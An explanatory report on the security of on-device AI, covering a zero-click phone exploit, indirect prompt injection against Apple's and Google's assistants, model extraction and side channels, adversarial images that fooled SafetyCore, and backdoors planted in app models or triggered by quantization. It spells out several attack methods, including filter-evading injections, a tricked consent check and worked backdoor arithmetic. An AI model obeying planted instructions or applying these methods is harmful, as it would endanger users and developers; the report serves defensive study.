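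iPhones and Macs contain the same Dolby decoder, but Project Zero has not managed to exploit it there. Apple compiles the decoder with an option that adds a check on the limits of each piece of memory. The arithmetic still goes wrong, but the check stops the write that would do the damage. It costs some speed. Apple's newest devices also have hardware that detects many memory errors. This would not have stopped the Dolby attack, because the decoder manages its own memory, but it could have hindered an attack on a driver. Pixels have had similar hardware since the Pixel 8, but it stays off unless the user turns on Advanced Protection, an optional high-security mode.

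Google at first rated both flaws as moderate. Code running in the decoder was still in a sandbox, and only someone already in a restricted part of the system could reach the driver. Each rating makes sense alone, but together the flaws let a stranger take full control of the phone. Samsung rated the Dolby flaw critical, and Google has since changed its rules to rate similar flaws critical too.

Pixels had fixes for both flaws by January 2026, but Project Zero had meanwhile checked whether the attack would work on the Pixel 10. Adapting the Dolby exploit took little more than updating memory positions. The Pixel 10 has no BigWave unit, but code in the decoder's sandbox can open the driver for the replacement unit, and that driver comes from the same developers. Jenkins and Horn found a flaw in it in two hours. The driver did not limit how much physical memory a program could map, so a large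 enough request also mapped the kernel. Reading and writing kernel memory took five lines of code, and the full exploit took less than a day to write.

AI features have also widened attackers' access to ordinary software in browsers. *Living off the Local Model* (2026), a study of the language model built into Chrome, describes a flaw that let a browser extension with basic permissions hijack the panel for Google's Gemini assistant. The extension could then reach the camera, microphone and local files. This attacker needs the user to install an extension, and so is in a much weaker position than one who needs only a phone number.

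The most direct remedy is to have automatic features process fewer file types. If Google Messages transcribed only the few formats that people actually send, a stranger could no longer reach the Dolby decoder, and hardly anyone would notice.

### How planted text becomes an instruction

Prompt injection works even when the software has no bugs. A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, so an app that summarizes web pages puts its own instruction ("summarize this page") in the same sequence as the text of the page. The model has learned to follow instructions, but it cannot reliably tell which tokens came from the developer and which from the author of the page. If the page contains an instruction addressed to the model, the model may follow it. Mint Security lists other places where an attacker could plant such text, including an email, a comment under an article and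 the memo line of a payment.

Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never types anything into the app. No single line of code causes the problem, so a developer can't fix it the way Dolby fixed its arithmetic. The developer can train the model to resist injected instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit what it can do. In a related attack, someone can slightly alter an image so that a vision model misreads it.

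Some web pages already contain instructions planted for AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 in every million. Most were hidden from human readers, for instance in page headers or code comments. Many were meant to keep AI crawlers from copying a site's content or to get AI systems to praise its owner, not to attack users. The search used known wordings, so the true number is higher.

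### RSAC's test of Apple's model

Apple lets apps use its on-device language model through the operating system. *Rotten Apples* describes how researchers at RSAC, which runs the security conference of the same name, attacked the model. As far as they could tell, apps have no direct access to the model's weights. An app sends a request to the system, which appears to filter the text before the model runs and filter the answer before returning it. If either filter rejects the text, the request fails.

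The researchers assumed that an app feeds emails, web pages or PDFs to the model and that an attacker controls part of that text. The attacker has to make the model abandon its task, and has to get forbidden content past both filters. To redirect the model, the researchers used a string of characters that an automated search had optimized. The string looks like gibberish to a person, but it makes the model follow whatever instruction accompanies it, even in the middle of innocent text. To get past the filters, they disguised the forbidden words with a text-formatting trick that kept the filters from recognizing them, though the screen would display them normally.

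Each trial combined three randomly chosen parts: a task for the app, such as changing a text to American spelling; an offensive or harmful sentence for the model to produce; and a Wikipedia paragraph to surround the attack. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 trials. Given the sample size, the estimated true rate is between about 67% and 83%, which is high enough to be useful to an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of people.

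An attack in this test succeeded if the model produced a sentence it should have refused to produce. The consequences for users depend on the app. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* suggests that an attacker might have reached health data through the fitness app SmartGym, or family videos through the video editor VLLO, but the trials did not demonstrate either. To steal health records, the attacker would need an app that gives the model both the records and the attacker's text, as well as a way to send data out. An app that only displays the model's answer could still show the user a false warning or a link to a fake login page.

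RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people used apps open to the attack. It based this on the number of App Store reviews, assuming that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write one. That assumption alone accounts for the tenfold range, so the estimate is a rough guess. The researchers saw no sign that anyone had used the attack. Apple hardened the system in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, but RSAC doesn't report the attack's success rate on those versions.

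### Are local models easier to inject than server models?

Models on phones are smaller than those on servers, and a small model might be worse at telling its task from an instruction planted by an attacker. Khodayari and colleagues tested this with planted instructions they had found on real web pages. They asked 13 models to summarize 100 pages, each in four formats, and checked all 5,200 answers by hand. Small models followed the planted instruction in 4.2% of runs, large ones in 1.2%, and medium-sized and closed commercial models in 0.6%. The gap was widest when the models received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. Small models followed the instruction in 8.0% of those runs. They also pointed out the instruction least often, in 4.8% of all runs, compared with 25.1% for the closed models.

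Size mattered even more in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), which tried 94 attack prompts on ten models small enough for a phone or laptop. Between 31% and 71% of the prompts worked on each of the four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and none worked on the six with 3 to 7 billion. Other attacks have worked on models in that larger range. RSAC broke Apple's 3-billion-parameter on-device model three times out of four, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed 47.0% of the injections in *Readable Before Actionable* (2026). The lack of successful attacks on the larger models in the first study is therefore probably due more to the 94 prompts, many of them from Reddit and other public collections, than to the models.

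Above the very smallest sizes, larger models are no more resistant to these attacks than smaller ones, and sometimes less. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), which tested models that sort documents by relevance, planted text usually influenced the larger models more. In *RIPA* (2026), which tested robots controlled by a language model, a model with 70 billion parameters obeyed every kind of injection, while one with 8 billion resisted the most blatant kind. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of cases but against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in only 8.4%. A plausible reason is that models that are better at following instructions are also better at following an attacker's instructions. Training also matters, since attacks succeeded against the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6% of cases, less than half the rate for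 GPT-5.

Based on these results, a local model's size is a poor guide to its safety. None of the tests compares Apple's on-device model with its server model, or Google's Gemini Nano with the full Gemini, under the same attack. That comparison would answer the question much better.

Attackers have a clear advantage when they practise against a local model. They can buy the same phone as their victims and try thousands of texts on it without Apple or Google seeing the failed attempts. The same practice against a server model could get them noticed and blocked. An attack that works on their phone will probably work on every phone with the same version of the model. Outsiders already study local models this way. Agyemang and Asante (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, examined the hundreds of small task-specific models that Apple builds into its systems.

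Attacks on a local model also take longer to fix. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how text in a WhatsApp or SMS notification could take control of Google's Gemini assistant on Android when the user asked it to read out new messages. Google confirmed 89 days after the report that its improved filters stopped the attack. Those filters run on Google's servers, so users had nothing to install, as The Hacker News (2026) notes. Apple released its hardened system 160 days after RSAC's report, and each owner then had to update. Two cases don't establish a rule, but a filter that ships with the operating system protects a device only after the user installs the update.

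### What the model is allowed to do

The Gemini case was more serious than RSAC's, even though Google could fix it faster, because the assistant could take actions. SafeBreach's researcher made it open a smart window, start a live Zoom stream from the user's phone, and invent messages from people the user knew. Google had already added a check that the user had agreed to such actions. The researcher got around it by making the assistant ask for permission in a way the user could not understand or did not hear, so that a "yes" to a harmless question counted as consent. The user still had to talk to the assistant, so this was not a zero-click attack.

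An app that uses Apple's on-device model is safer because the operating system keeps the app out of other apps' data, and the model can use only what the app gives it. A hijacked summary in a news app can mislead the user, but it can't open a window. The operating system provides this protection, which would apply equally if the app sent its text to a server.

A planted message can do more harm when the assistant is part of the operating system. Apple's upgraded Siri carries out tasks across apps, and Sullivan (2026) explains in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that it needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years. One planted email could then influence an assistant that can also access the calendar and photos. Chung and Badhe (2026) argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that running a model locally determines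 only where the computation happens, not who gathers the data for the model or which actions the model may take. Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, examined public documents on systems from Apple, Google and Microsoft. All the systems reached only level 1 on a scale from 0 to 3 for limiting the data available for each task. The low scores may partly reflect thin documentation, since the researchers did not test the products.

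Chrome restricts websites' use of its built-in model even less. According to TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, once Gemini Nano is on a computer, any site with an encrypted connection can run it without asking permission, as often as it likes. This does not by itself give the site access to the user's files. The larger risk comes from sites that run the model on text from strangers, such as reviews or comments, and then act on the answer.

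Phone agents read the screen and tap buttons for the user, which exposes them to untrusted text and gives them broad powers. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) planted instructions inside Android apps and gave agents ordinary tasks. The attacks succeeded in 66.9% of scored runs with Gemini-3-Pro and in 51.2% with the weakest version of Gemini-3-Flash. Both are server models, and no small local model is yet as good at operating a phone, but a local agent would read the same screens. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions lowered the rate for the standard Flash version from 57.9% to 41.5%, which is still far too high for an agent that can send money.

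Developers are therefore adding checks outside the model that reads the untrusted text. Google calls its browsing agent in Chrome "inherently vulnerable" to indirect injection and has a separate model review the agent's actions. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) proposes using Gemini Nano as a guard in the browser, backed by a server model. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a protected area for personal data and AI agents that should let only the final answer out. This could stop a compromised agent from sending a whole mailbox to a stranger, but the planted text could still change the answer.

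## Can the model be copied off a device, and what does a copy allow?

Models can usually be copied off a device. Anyone who owns a phone can extract the models from many of its apps, often just by reading a file. Encryption makes this harder but can't prevent it, because the phone has to decrypt a model before running it. With a copy, an attacker can use the model without paying for it, practise attacks in private, and calculate tiny changes to an image that make the model misread it. In 2025, researchers did this to the nudity filter that Google provides for Android phones.

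### Reading the model file

An ordinary program is stored on the phone as machine instructions, which take skill and patience to turn back into something a person can follow. A model file is much easier to study because those instructions are in the runtime that executes it, as Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine explain in *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025). Writing a fast runtime for every chip takes so much work that most developers use one of a few existing ones, most of which are open source. Their file formats have recognizable features, such as a fixed marker near the beginning, so an attacker can unpack an app and search for the marker to find the model.

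*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) was the first large-scale study of how many developers leave their models open to copying. The researchers collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models.

To recognize encrypted files automatically, the researchers calculated each file's entropy, a measure of how evenly it uses the 256 possible byte values:

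H = −(p₀ log₂ p₀ + p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₂₅₅ log₂ p₂₅₅)

where pᵢ is the share of bytes with the value i. If all the values are equally common, H is 8, the maximum. Encrypted data looks random and comes very close to this. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, because some values occur much more often than others. The researchers counted a model as encrypted if it scored at least 7.99 and was not simply a compressed file.

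Unprotected models are still common. In November 2026, Agyemang and Asante reported that 368 of the 1,137 model files and related items they collected from Apple's systems had readable weights. Their analyzer detected no encryption or obfuscation on any of the weights. Many items also carried an internal label unique to each build, which could help an outsider link releases or notice a model that Apple had not announced. Apple may have decided that small models for narrow tasks are not worth protecting, but a company that sells face recognition would lose more if its model were copied.

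### Capturing the model after decryption

Encryption protects a model on a phone less well than it protects a message between two people who both keep the key secret, because the phone's user may be the attacker. The app on the phone has the key or can fetch it, and it normally decrypts the model in main memory before passing it to the runtime.

An owner with root access to the phone can attach a tool that watches the app, intercept the model as the runtime loads it, and save a copy. Since most runtimes are open source, finding the right moment to intercept the model is not especially hard. Some apps download the model each time they need it instead of storing it, but Guyomard and colleagues point out that the same method captures those models. A developer could instead decrypt and run the model inside a trusted execution environment, if the phone lets the app use one.

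Sun and colleagues used fairly simple tools of this kind and recovered decrypted models from 66% of the protected apps. That percentage probably covers only the apps they ran, since they report that 347 apps, or 43% of all those with protected models, used the 18 different models they extracted. Many developers license the same face or text recognition software from companies such as SenseTime and Face++, so one extraction can expose the model used in dozens of apps. A few developers had encrypted their models several times over, which made no difference because the final decrypted version still appeared in memory.

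*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues) showed that an attacker can often use a model without extracting it. The tool looks for the functions an app uses to call its model, then runs the app on the researchers' own phone and calls those functions with new input. The app itself finds the model, decrypts it and passes any licence check.

The team started with 427,471 popular free apps that were on Google Play in September 2021. After discarding apps that had no on-device AI or did not run properly, they tested 1,511 and got correct results from 1,250, or 83%. Success depended on how the app stored its models:

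| Protection | Apps tested | Apps whose model the tool could use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 401 | 274 (68%) |
| Custom file format | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |
| Encryption | 85 | 38 (45%) |

A custom format stops an attacker from opening the file with standard software, but it did not stop this method. The method succeeded more often with custom formats than with unprotected models, perhaps because many of the apps with custom formats contain the same commercial software. Encryption did help, but the tool still succeeded with nearly half of the 85 apps that used it, and 85 is a small sample. Only 2% of the 15,435 models in all the apps were encrypted. These apps are now five years old, so the percentages may have changed.

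### Measuring the chip from outside

An attacker who can't access the memory may still learn about the model from a side channel, which is information leaked by a computation's timing, power use or radiation. Circuits draw current when they switch, and how much they switch depends on the numbers they are processing. The current also produces weak radio waves.

Cache timing requires software running on the device instead of instruments. The attacker's program fills the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, with its own data. It waits while the model runs, then measures how long its data takes to read back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the model used. Huang and colleagues describe an attack, DeepCache, that uses this method to infer a model's operations and their settings.

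*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough attack of this kind on a commercial NPU. The researchers used a Coral Dev Board, a small computer with Google's Edge TPU. They removed the fan and heat sink, moved a sensitive radio probe over the chip with a motorized table, and measured the signal at 100 points. The signal was strong at 500 megahertz, which they took to be the chip's clock speed. This fits the chip's advertised performance. If the grid has 64 × 64 units, as they assumed, it can perform 2 × 64 × 64 × 500 million operations per second, or about 4 TOPS.

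They fixed the probe over the spot with the strongest signal and recorded the radiation with an oscilloscope while the chip ran a model they treated as unknown. They aimed to recover its architecture, meaning the type, size and settings of every layer. A single layer can have about 5,500 configurations. Its signal also depends on the data it receives from earlier layers, so two layers have about 30 million possible combinations, and a whole network has far too many to test.

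The researchers solved this by working through the network one layer at a time, in order. They ran every possible first layer on the same board and compared each recording with the one from the unknown model. They scored each comparison by correlation, which is 1 when two curves rise and fall together and near 0 when they are unrelated. They kept the best match, then tried every possible second layer after it, and so on. Each layer therefore added only about 5,500 tests.

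Across 18 real image models, the attack recovered the architecture with 99.91% accuracy, and its mistakes were small. In one model with 308 settings, the only error was a count of 963 neurons in a layer that had 965. But each layer took about three hours, so the largest model, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

TPUXtract does not recover the weights, which hold what the model learned in training. Many developers use a published architecture, so knowing the architecture may be worth little by itself. The method requires the attacker to run other models on the same device. For some networks, the researchers also had to assume the attacker would correctly guess which earlier layers feed into a later one. They tested the method on an open development kit. A phone's NPU shares a crowded chip with other processors, which would probably make the signal harder to isolate.

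Other side-channel attacks do recover weights, usually once the architecture is known. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so the attacker can estimate how much power the chip would use to process a series of known inputs with each value, then pick the value whose estimates best match the measurements. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used a probe close to a GPU to extract weights from its Tensor Cores, the units that do most of its AI work. They also detected leakage from language models through glass from 100 centimetres away, but that experiment was exploratory and did not extract a model. Desktop and server GPUs also use far more power than a phone's NPU, so these results may not carry over to phones.

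The same measurements can also expose the user's data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used radiation from the Coral Edge TPU to recover the input to a model, which for the skin app would be the photo. To steal a photo this way, an attacker would need to measure the victim's device while it processes the picture, whereas someone stealing a model can measure their own device for as long as they need.

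For most AI models on phones, an attacker has little reason to buy a probe station because a file search or a memory capture would be enough. Side channels are a more serious concern for valuable models in devices that block both of these methods.

### A defence for chips already sold

Most defences against side channels require changes to the hardware or compiler, so they can't protect an Edge TPU that someone has already bought. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, who also developed TPUXtract, describe a defence that changes only how the developer trains the model. The developer trains several versions of each layer, which have different weights but do the same job. Any version of one layer works with any version of the next, and the device chooses a version of each layer at random every time it runs the model. With three versions of each of ten layers, there are 3¹⁰,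 or 59,049, possible combinations.

An attacker who compares thousands of recordings now mixes signals from different weights. To measure the effect, the researchers recorded the chip processing one fixed input and then a series of random inputs, and calculated:

t = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)

Here μ is the average signal for each set of recordings, σ² is the signal's variance (how widely it varies) and N is the number of recordings. A large t means the signal reveals something about the data. Testers usually treat a t below 4.5 as no detectable leak. Switching versions increases the variance without changing the difference between the averages, so t falls.

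In a small network for recognizing digits, using two versions of each layer reduced the second layer's peak t from 312 to 101. The first layer's peak fell only from 155 to 152, because much of its signal comes from the input, which the defence does not hide. With eight versions trained to be very different, t fell below 4.5 for most of the second layer, but the first layer still peaked at 42.

The test with eight versions used 20,000 recordings, while the earlier test used 100,000. According to the formula, t grows with the square root of the number of recordings, so an attacker with five times as many would get t values about 2.2 times as high. The defence therefore makes an attack take more time and resources, but a patient attacker could still succeed.

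Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, but the protected models took between 2.6 and 5.6 times as long to run. The Edge TPU has no instruction for choosing between alternatives, so it has to process every version and multiply the unwanted ones by zero. Protecting only the first two layers of the image classifier EfficientNet cut its speed from 51 pictures per second to 16. Its file grew by only 4%, but the digit network's file grew to as much as 4.3 times its original size. Such a slowdown would rule out the defence for many cameras, but it would probably be acceptable for a door lock that checks one face at a time.

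### Finding out whose data trained the model

A model can also reveal information about people in its training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a particular record and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. If a clinic trained the skin app's model only on photos of its melanoma patients, learning that someone's photo was in the set would reveal their diagnosis. The attack is possible because models are often more confident about examples used in training.

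Many small devices never show this confidence. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, tested whether power use reveals it. They ran small image classifiers on two kinds of microcontroller. For each, they trained four similar models on separate data, then recorded the power use of an identical board as these models processed pictures from inside and outside their training sets. They trained a second program to tell the two kinds of recording apart and used it on the target classifier.

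The attack's score was the probability that it ranked a random training example above a random new one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.91. The highest came from a model that would be too inaccurate to sell. It classified 94% of its training pictures correctly but only 19% of new ones, when guessing among the ten categories would get 10% right. The attack scored only 0.62 on a more useful digit recognizer, which classified 92% of new pictures correctly.

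An attacker who wants to expose individuals also has to avoid flagging the wrong people. When set to wrongly flag at most 1% of new pictures, the attack identified 22% of the training examples in the best case and under 9% in 14 of the 16 tests. For the digit recognizer, it identified between 1.4% and 3%, hardly better than chance. These results are a good reason to avoid overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training data instead of learning general patterns, but they are weak evidence that well-trained models pose a danger, especially since the attacker also needs physical access to the device.

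Someone with a copy of the model can skip the power measurements and read its confidence directly. In the same study, this raised the highest score from 0.91 to 0.94.

### Stealing and practising

The most obvious use for a copied model is to put it in another product. Sun and colleagues estimate that a theft could cost the companies involved millions of dollars in lost investment and sales. Since developers can't reliably prevent copying, some researchers aim to help them prove it afterwards. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues propose a way to add a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership, to models already on devices. A watermark could help in a lawsuit against a competitor, but it wouldn't deter an anonymous attacker who wants to fool the model.

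A copy lets that attacker practise without a server detecting it. An attacker who can use a model but not read it can still train a substitute on its answers. Ren and colleagues did this by putting up to 24,000 face pictures through an app's smile detector. They then altered pictures to fool the substitute. The more answers they had trained it on, the more often those pictures also fooled the original.

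Sometimes the attacker doesn't need the app's answers, because many developers adapt a free public model to their own task. Huang and colleagues cite an attack that identified the public model behind an app, built a similar model from it, and used the similar model to fool 38 of 53 Android apps. Encrypting the app's model would make the public original harder to identify, but would not remove this weakness.

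### How a gradient misleads a model

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong output. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which alteration to make instead of searching for one.

Training depends on a loss L, a number that is large when the model's answer is wrong. The developer calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how much it would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates the gradient with respect to the input x, such as the pixels of a picture. The simplest attack then changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the loss:

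x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and its sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel.

Suppose a nudity filter consists of a single neuron that looks at three pixels. Its weights are 2, −1 and 3, and its constant b is −2.5. A picture with pixel values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 gives

y = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.8 − 2.5 = 0.8

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), converts y to a probability p of 0.69. The filter correctly classifies the picture as explicit because p is above 0.5. The usual loss for an explicit picture is −ln p, and its gradient for each pixel is (p − 1) times that pixel's weight, which gives −0.62, 0.31 and −0.93. To increase the loss, the attacker lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second. With ε = 0.2, the new values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Now y is −0.4 and p is 0.40, so the filter lets the picture through.

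A change of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be easy to see, but real pictures have far more pixels, so each one can change much less. Imagine a neuron that reads all 150,528 values of the skin app's photo, with weights of 0.002 or −0.002. If ε is 0.01, each value changes by less than three steps out of 255, which is hard to notice. An attacker who has the weights can choose the sign of each change so that they all push y in the same direction, shifting it by 150,528 × 0.002 × 0.01, or about 3. That is enough to take p from 0.88 to 0.27. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, typically shifting y by less than 0.01.

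In a real network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so attackers usually take many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. This method is called projected gradient descent.

Quantization initially makes it hard to get a useful gradient from a copied model. The chip rounds its numbers, so the output changes in jumps, and the gradient between jumps is zero. Phone runtimes also generally leave out the code for calculating gradients. But the model file contains the scale and zero point, so the attacker can convert the stored integers back into approximate weights and build a copy that uses floating-point numbers and has a usable gradient.

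### How researchers defeated SafetyCore

Google introduced SafetyCore in November 2024 as an Android service that other apps can use to detect sensitive images. When Guyomard and colleagues studied it, only Google Messages used it. If a picture appears to contain nudity, Messages blurs it and shows a warning. The model runs on the phone so that private pictures don't have to go to Google.

The researchers, who work at the security company Skyld AI, examined the service on a Pixel 6. They found an unencrypted model in the format of Google's own runtime among the files it had downloaded, so they didn't need to capture anything from memory.

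The researchers then had to work out what the model's outputs meant. The model takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same size as in the skin app, and produces four outputs. Each passes through a sigmoid, so the model can apply several labels to the same picture. In their tests, explicit pictures produced some outputs above 0.5, and harmless pictures produced none. From this they inferred which loss function Google had probably used in training.

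The researchers used an existing research tool to convert the model from 8-bit integers to floating-point numbers and saw no significant difference in its behaviour. They then used projected gradient descent to alter three harmless pictures and sent them to an Android phone. Google Messages blurred all three and warned of possible nudity.

Guyomard and colleagues explain that the same method can make an explicit picture pass as harmless, but they published no examples for ethical reasons, so the demonstration in Messages covers only false alarms. An attacker can test each picture on a copy of the model before sending it. Every Android device had the same model, so a picture that the copy misclassified should also be misclassified on the recipient's phone.

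The attack has limits. The researchers resized the pictures to the model's exact dimensions and saved them in a format that keeps every pixel, because JPEG compression would have removed some of the changes. An altered picture might also fail after Google updates the model, though the attacker could extract the new version and start again. The researchers also tried to reconstruct training images from the model. Success would have created a serious privacy problem given the subject of the images, but the attempt failed, probably because the images in each category were too varied.

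Google could delay the next attacker by encrypting the model. It could also compress every picture again before checking it, which would probably disrupt the simplest attacks. Training the model on adversarial examples would make it harder to fool, but tends to reduce its accuracy on normal pictures. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on the security of local models. About a third of the papers on attacks dealt with adversarial examples, but none of the papers on defences did. Half of the defences were meant to protect the developer's intellectual property.

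Most phone security protects the owner from other people, but a local safety filter also has to work against people who own a phone with the same filter. With SafetyCore, the person trying to get past the filter is the sender of the picture. With parental controls, it may be the child holding the phone, who could also try to turn the filter off. A filter on a server would be harder to study, but phones would have to send it every private picture for checking. SafetyCore can still protect people from most unwanted pictures, since few senders will calculate a gradient to get past it, but it is much less suitable for stopping someone determined to get a picture through.

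### How many of these attacks are practical?

Huang and colleagues list five open problems that limit the published attacks in practice. Two are that attackers who alter the model must hide the change and find the few weights that matter among millions. Another is that attacks that drain the battery by making the model do extra work depend on the chip. They cancel the energy a chip saves by skipping zeros, so they don't work on chips that don't save energy this way.

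The other two problems directly concern copied models. One is that the phone's user normally controls the input, so an attacker who has calculated an adversarial example may have no way to deliver it. This objection is strong for the skin app, because users photograph their own skin and have no reason to fool the model. An outsider would have to change the picture between the camera and the model, and anyone who could do that could probably also change the diagnosis on the screen.

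The objection is much weaker when the model judges material from other people. For example, the sender chooses the picture that SafetyCore checks. Sun and colleagues also extracted models that detect malware and models that check whether a camera is seeing a live person or a photo. In both cases, the person trying to get past the model supplies the input. But an attacker who uses a face or an altered road sign has to fool the model through a camera, which is harder than changing the pixels of a file.

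A developer may still use unusual encryption or a private runtime, which makes the model hard to find and reconstruct. DeMistify's results only partly support this. Encryption roughly halved its success rate compared with all apps, but custom formats offered no protection against an attacker who let the app run the model. Such an attacker gets answers instead of weights and has to train a substitute before calculating gradients, which takes more work and gives less reliable results.

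## Can a model on a device be altered without anyone noticing?

In many cases, a model on a device can be altered without anyone noticing. The altered model still runs and gives plausible answers, so its user has little reason to suspect it. Researchers have put hidden backdoors into the models of 54 Android apps without setting off antivirus scanners, and reversed most test outputs of one of Apple's system models by changing 16 bytes. They have also built language models that behave well until someone quantizes them. Cryptographic checks can detect any change to a file, but only if they run at the right moment, and a harmful model will still pass if its developer signed it.

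An attacker can change a model at five points:

| Where the change happens | What the attacker needs | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Before shipping | Influence over the training data, a public model or the quantization tool | Testing the final model, if the tests include the trigger |
| In the app package | A copy of the app, and a user who installs the altered version | The app's signature |
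| In storage | Permission to write to the model file | Comparing the file with the original before loading it |
| In memory | Control of the kernel or of DMA, or a way to disturb the memory chips | Checking the weights again while the model is in use |
| During computation | Usually physical access to the chip | Computing the result twice and comparing |

In the last two cases the model file stays intact, so comparing it with the original reveals nothing.

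### Adding a branch to an app's model

An attacker can add a backdoor to a finished model without retraining it or having its training data. Li, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *DeepPayload*, unpacked Android apps, converted each model file back into its graph of operations, and added a second path from the input to the output. The path contains a small network that detects a trigger, such as a red warning icon, and a few operations that choose between the model's original answer and the attacker's.

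Neural networks have no "if" instruction, so the choice has to be arithmetic. The added network produces a number m, which is 1 if it detects the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The altered model then outputs

y = m × a + (1 − m) × b

where a is the attacker's answer and b is the original model's. When m is 0, the app gives exactly the answer it always gave. In the skin app, a sticker placed beside a melanoma could make the model call it harmless.

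The researchers tried this on 116 apps, and 54 still ran normally afterwards. These included a payment app with more than 100 million downloads and an app that detects skin cancer. In tests on five standard models, the extra path added less than 2 milliseconds and lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, because it sometimes detected a trigger that wasn't there. VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus scanners, flagged none of the altered apps. The scanners look mainly at program code, which the attack doesn't change.

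The 93.5% success rate that Li and colleagues report is the detector's accuracy on pictures with and without a warning icon, the easiest of three triggers. The detector recognized the icon in 89.3% of the pictures that contained it, and a handwritten sign in only 58.1%. A missed trigger matters more in an attack on a car, which passes a road sign once, than in one on a door camera, where the attacker can hold the sign up again.

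The victim also has to run the altered app. Of the 62 apps on which the attack failed, 34 had a defence against repackaging, such as checking their own signature and refusing to run. The other 28 failures came from limits of the prototype, such as unfamiliar file formats, which an attacker could probably overcome. Some apps download their model or keep it in shared storage, so an attacker could replace it without altering the app.

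*MalModel* describes a way to hide malicious software in a model's parameters. The software can collect text messages and take screenshots. The method worked on 41% of the apps with local models, and VirusTotal detected nothing.

### Changing only the weights

An extra branch is visible to anyone who inspects the model's structure, and Li and colleagues suggest scanning for such branches. An attacker who changes only the weights leaves the structure unchanged. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes one such attack, TYPHON, published in 2026. TYPHON reconstructs a writable copy of the model, calculates new values for selected weights directly, and replaces the old values with them. The altered model can perform badly, or it can contain a backdoor while still answering ordinary inputs normally.

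The survey gives no success rate for TYPHON, but it reports that THEMIS, the watermarking tool described earlier, which rewrites weights in a similar way, worked on 327 of 403 apps. THEMIS reduced accuracy by up to 12.76% when the person using it had no labelled data, and an attacker often has none. A loss that large could lead someone to notice the change. The survey's first author led the work on both tools, so an independent test of TYPHON would be valuable.

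Agyemang and Asante altered models that are part of the operating system. One determines whether an iPhone groups events together or shows the most recent. Its weight file is 208 bytes, and the researchers overwrote four weights, or 16 bytes. The model then gave the opposite result with full confidence for seven of eight test inputs, and the eighth became a tie. In a second model, which predicts whether the user will engage with a widget, changing 64 bytes reversed every test output. The system loaded both altered files normally.

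Four weights are a large share of a model file that holds about 50 numbers, so the result is weak evidence of how many changes a language model would need. The researchers also used a virtual iPhone with its protections removed. An attacker with that much control of a real phone could read the owner's messages, which is more useful than changing a widget. Tampering makes more sense in an alarm camera or a door lock, where the attacker wants to control the model's answer.

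### Backdoors that appear after rounding

Developers often test a model at full precision and quantize it afterwards, and an attacker can exploit the difference between the two versions. Under the rounding rule explained earlier, with a scale of 0.02, every weight between 0.51 and 0.53 becomes 26. Changing a weight within that range leaves the quantized model unchanged, but lowering it slightly past 0.51 changes the 26 to 25.

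Suppose a lock opens when the output of one neuron is above 0. The neuron has 100 inputs, which are all 1 when the attacker's sticker is in view and mostly 0 otherwise. Its constant b is −51.5, which the chip stores with enough bits to keep it accurate.

| | Honest model | Attacker's model |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight at full precision | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| Output when the sticker is in view | 50.9 − 51.5 = −0.6 | 51.1 − 51.5 = −0.4 |
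| Each weight after rounding | 25, read as 0.50 | 26, read as 0.52 |
| Output when the sticker is in view | 50 − 51.5 = −1.5 | 52 − 51.5 = 0.5 |

Both models keep the lock closed at full precision, but the attacker's model opens it after rounding. The attacker chose the weights so that all 100 rounding errors add up instead of mostly cancelling out.

In a real attack, the attacker first trains a model with the backdoor, then works out how far each weight can move without changing the value it rounds to when quantized. The attacker retrains the full-precision weights within those limits until the model behaves normally, then publishes this version. Anyone who quantizes it in the format the attacker expected gets the malicious model.

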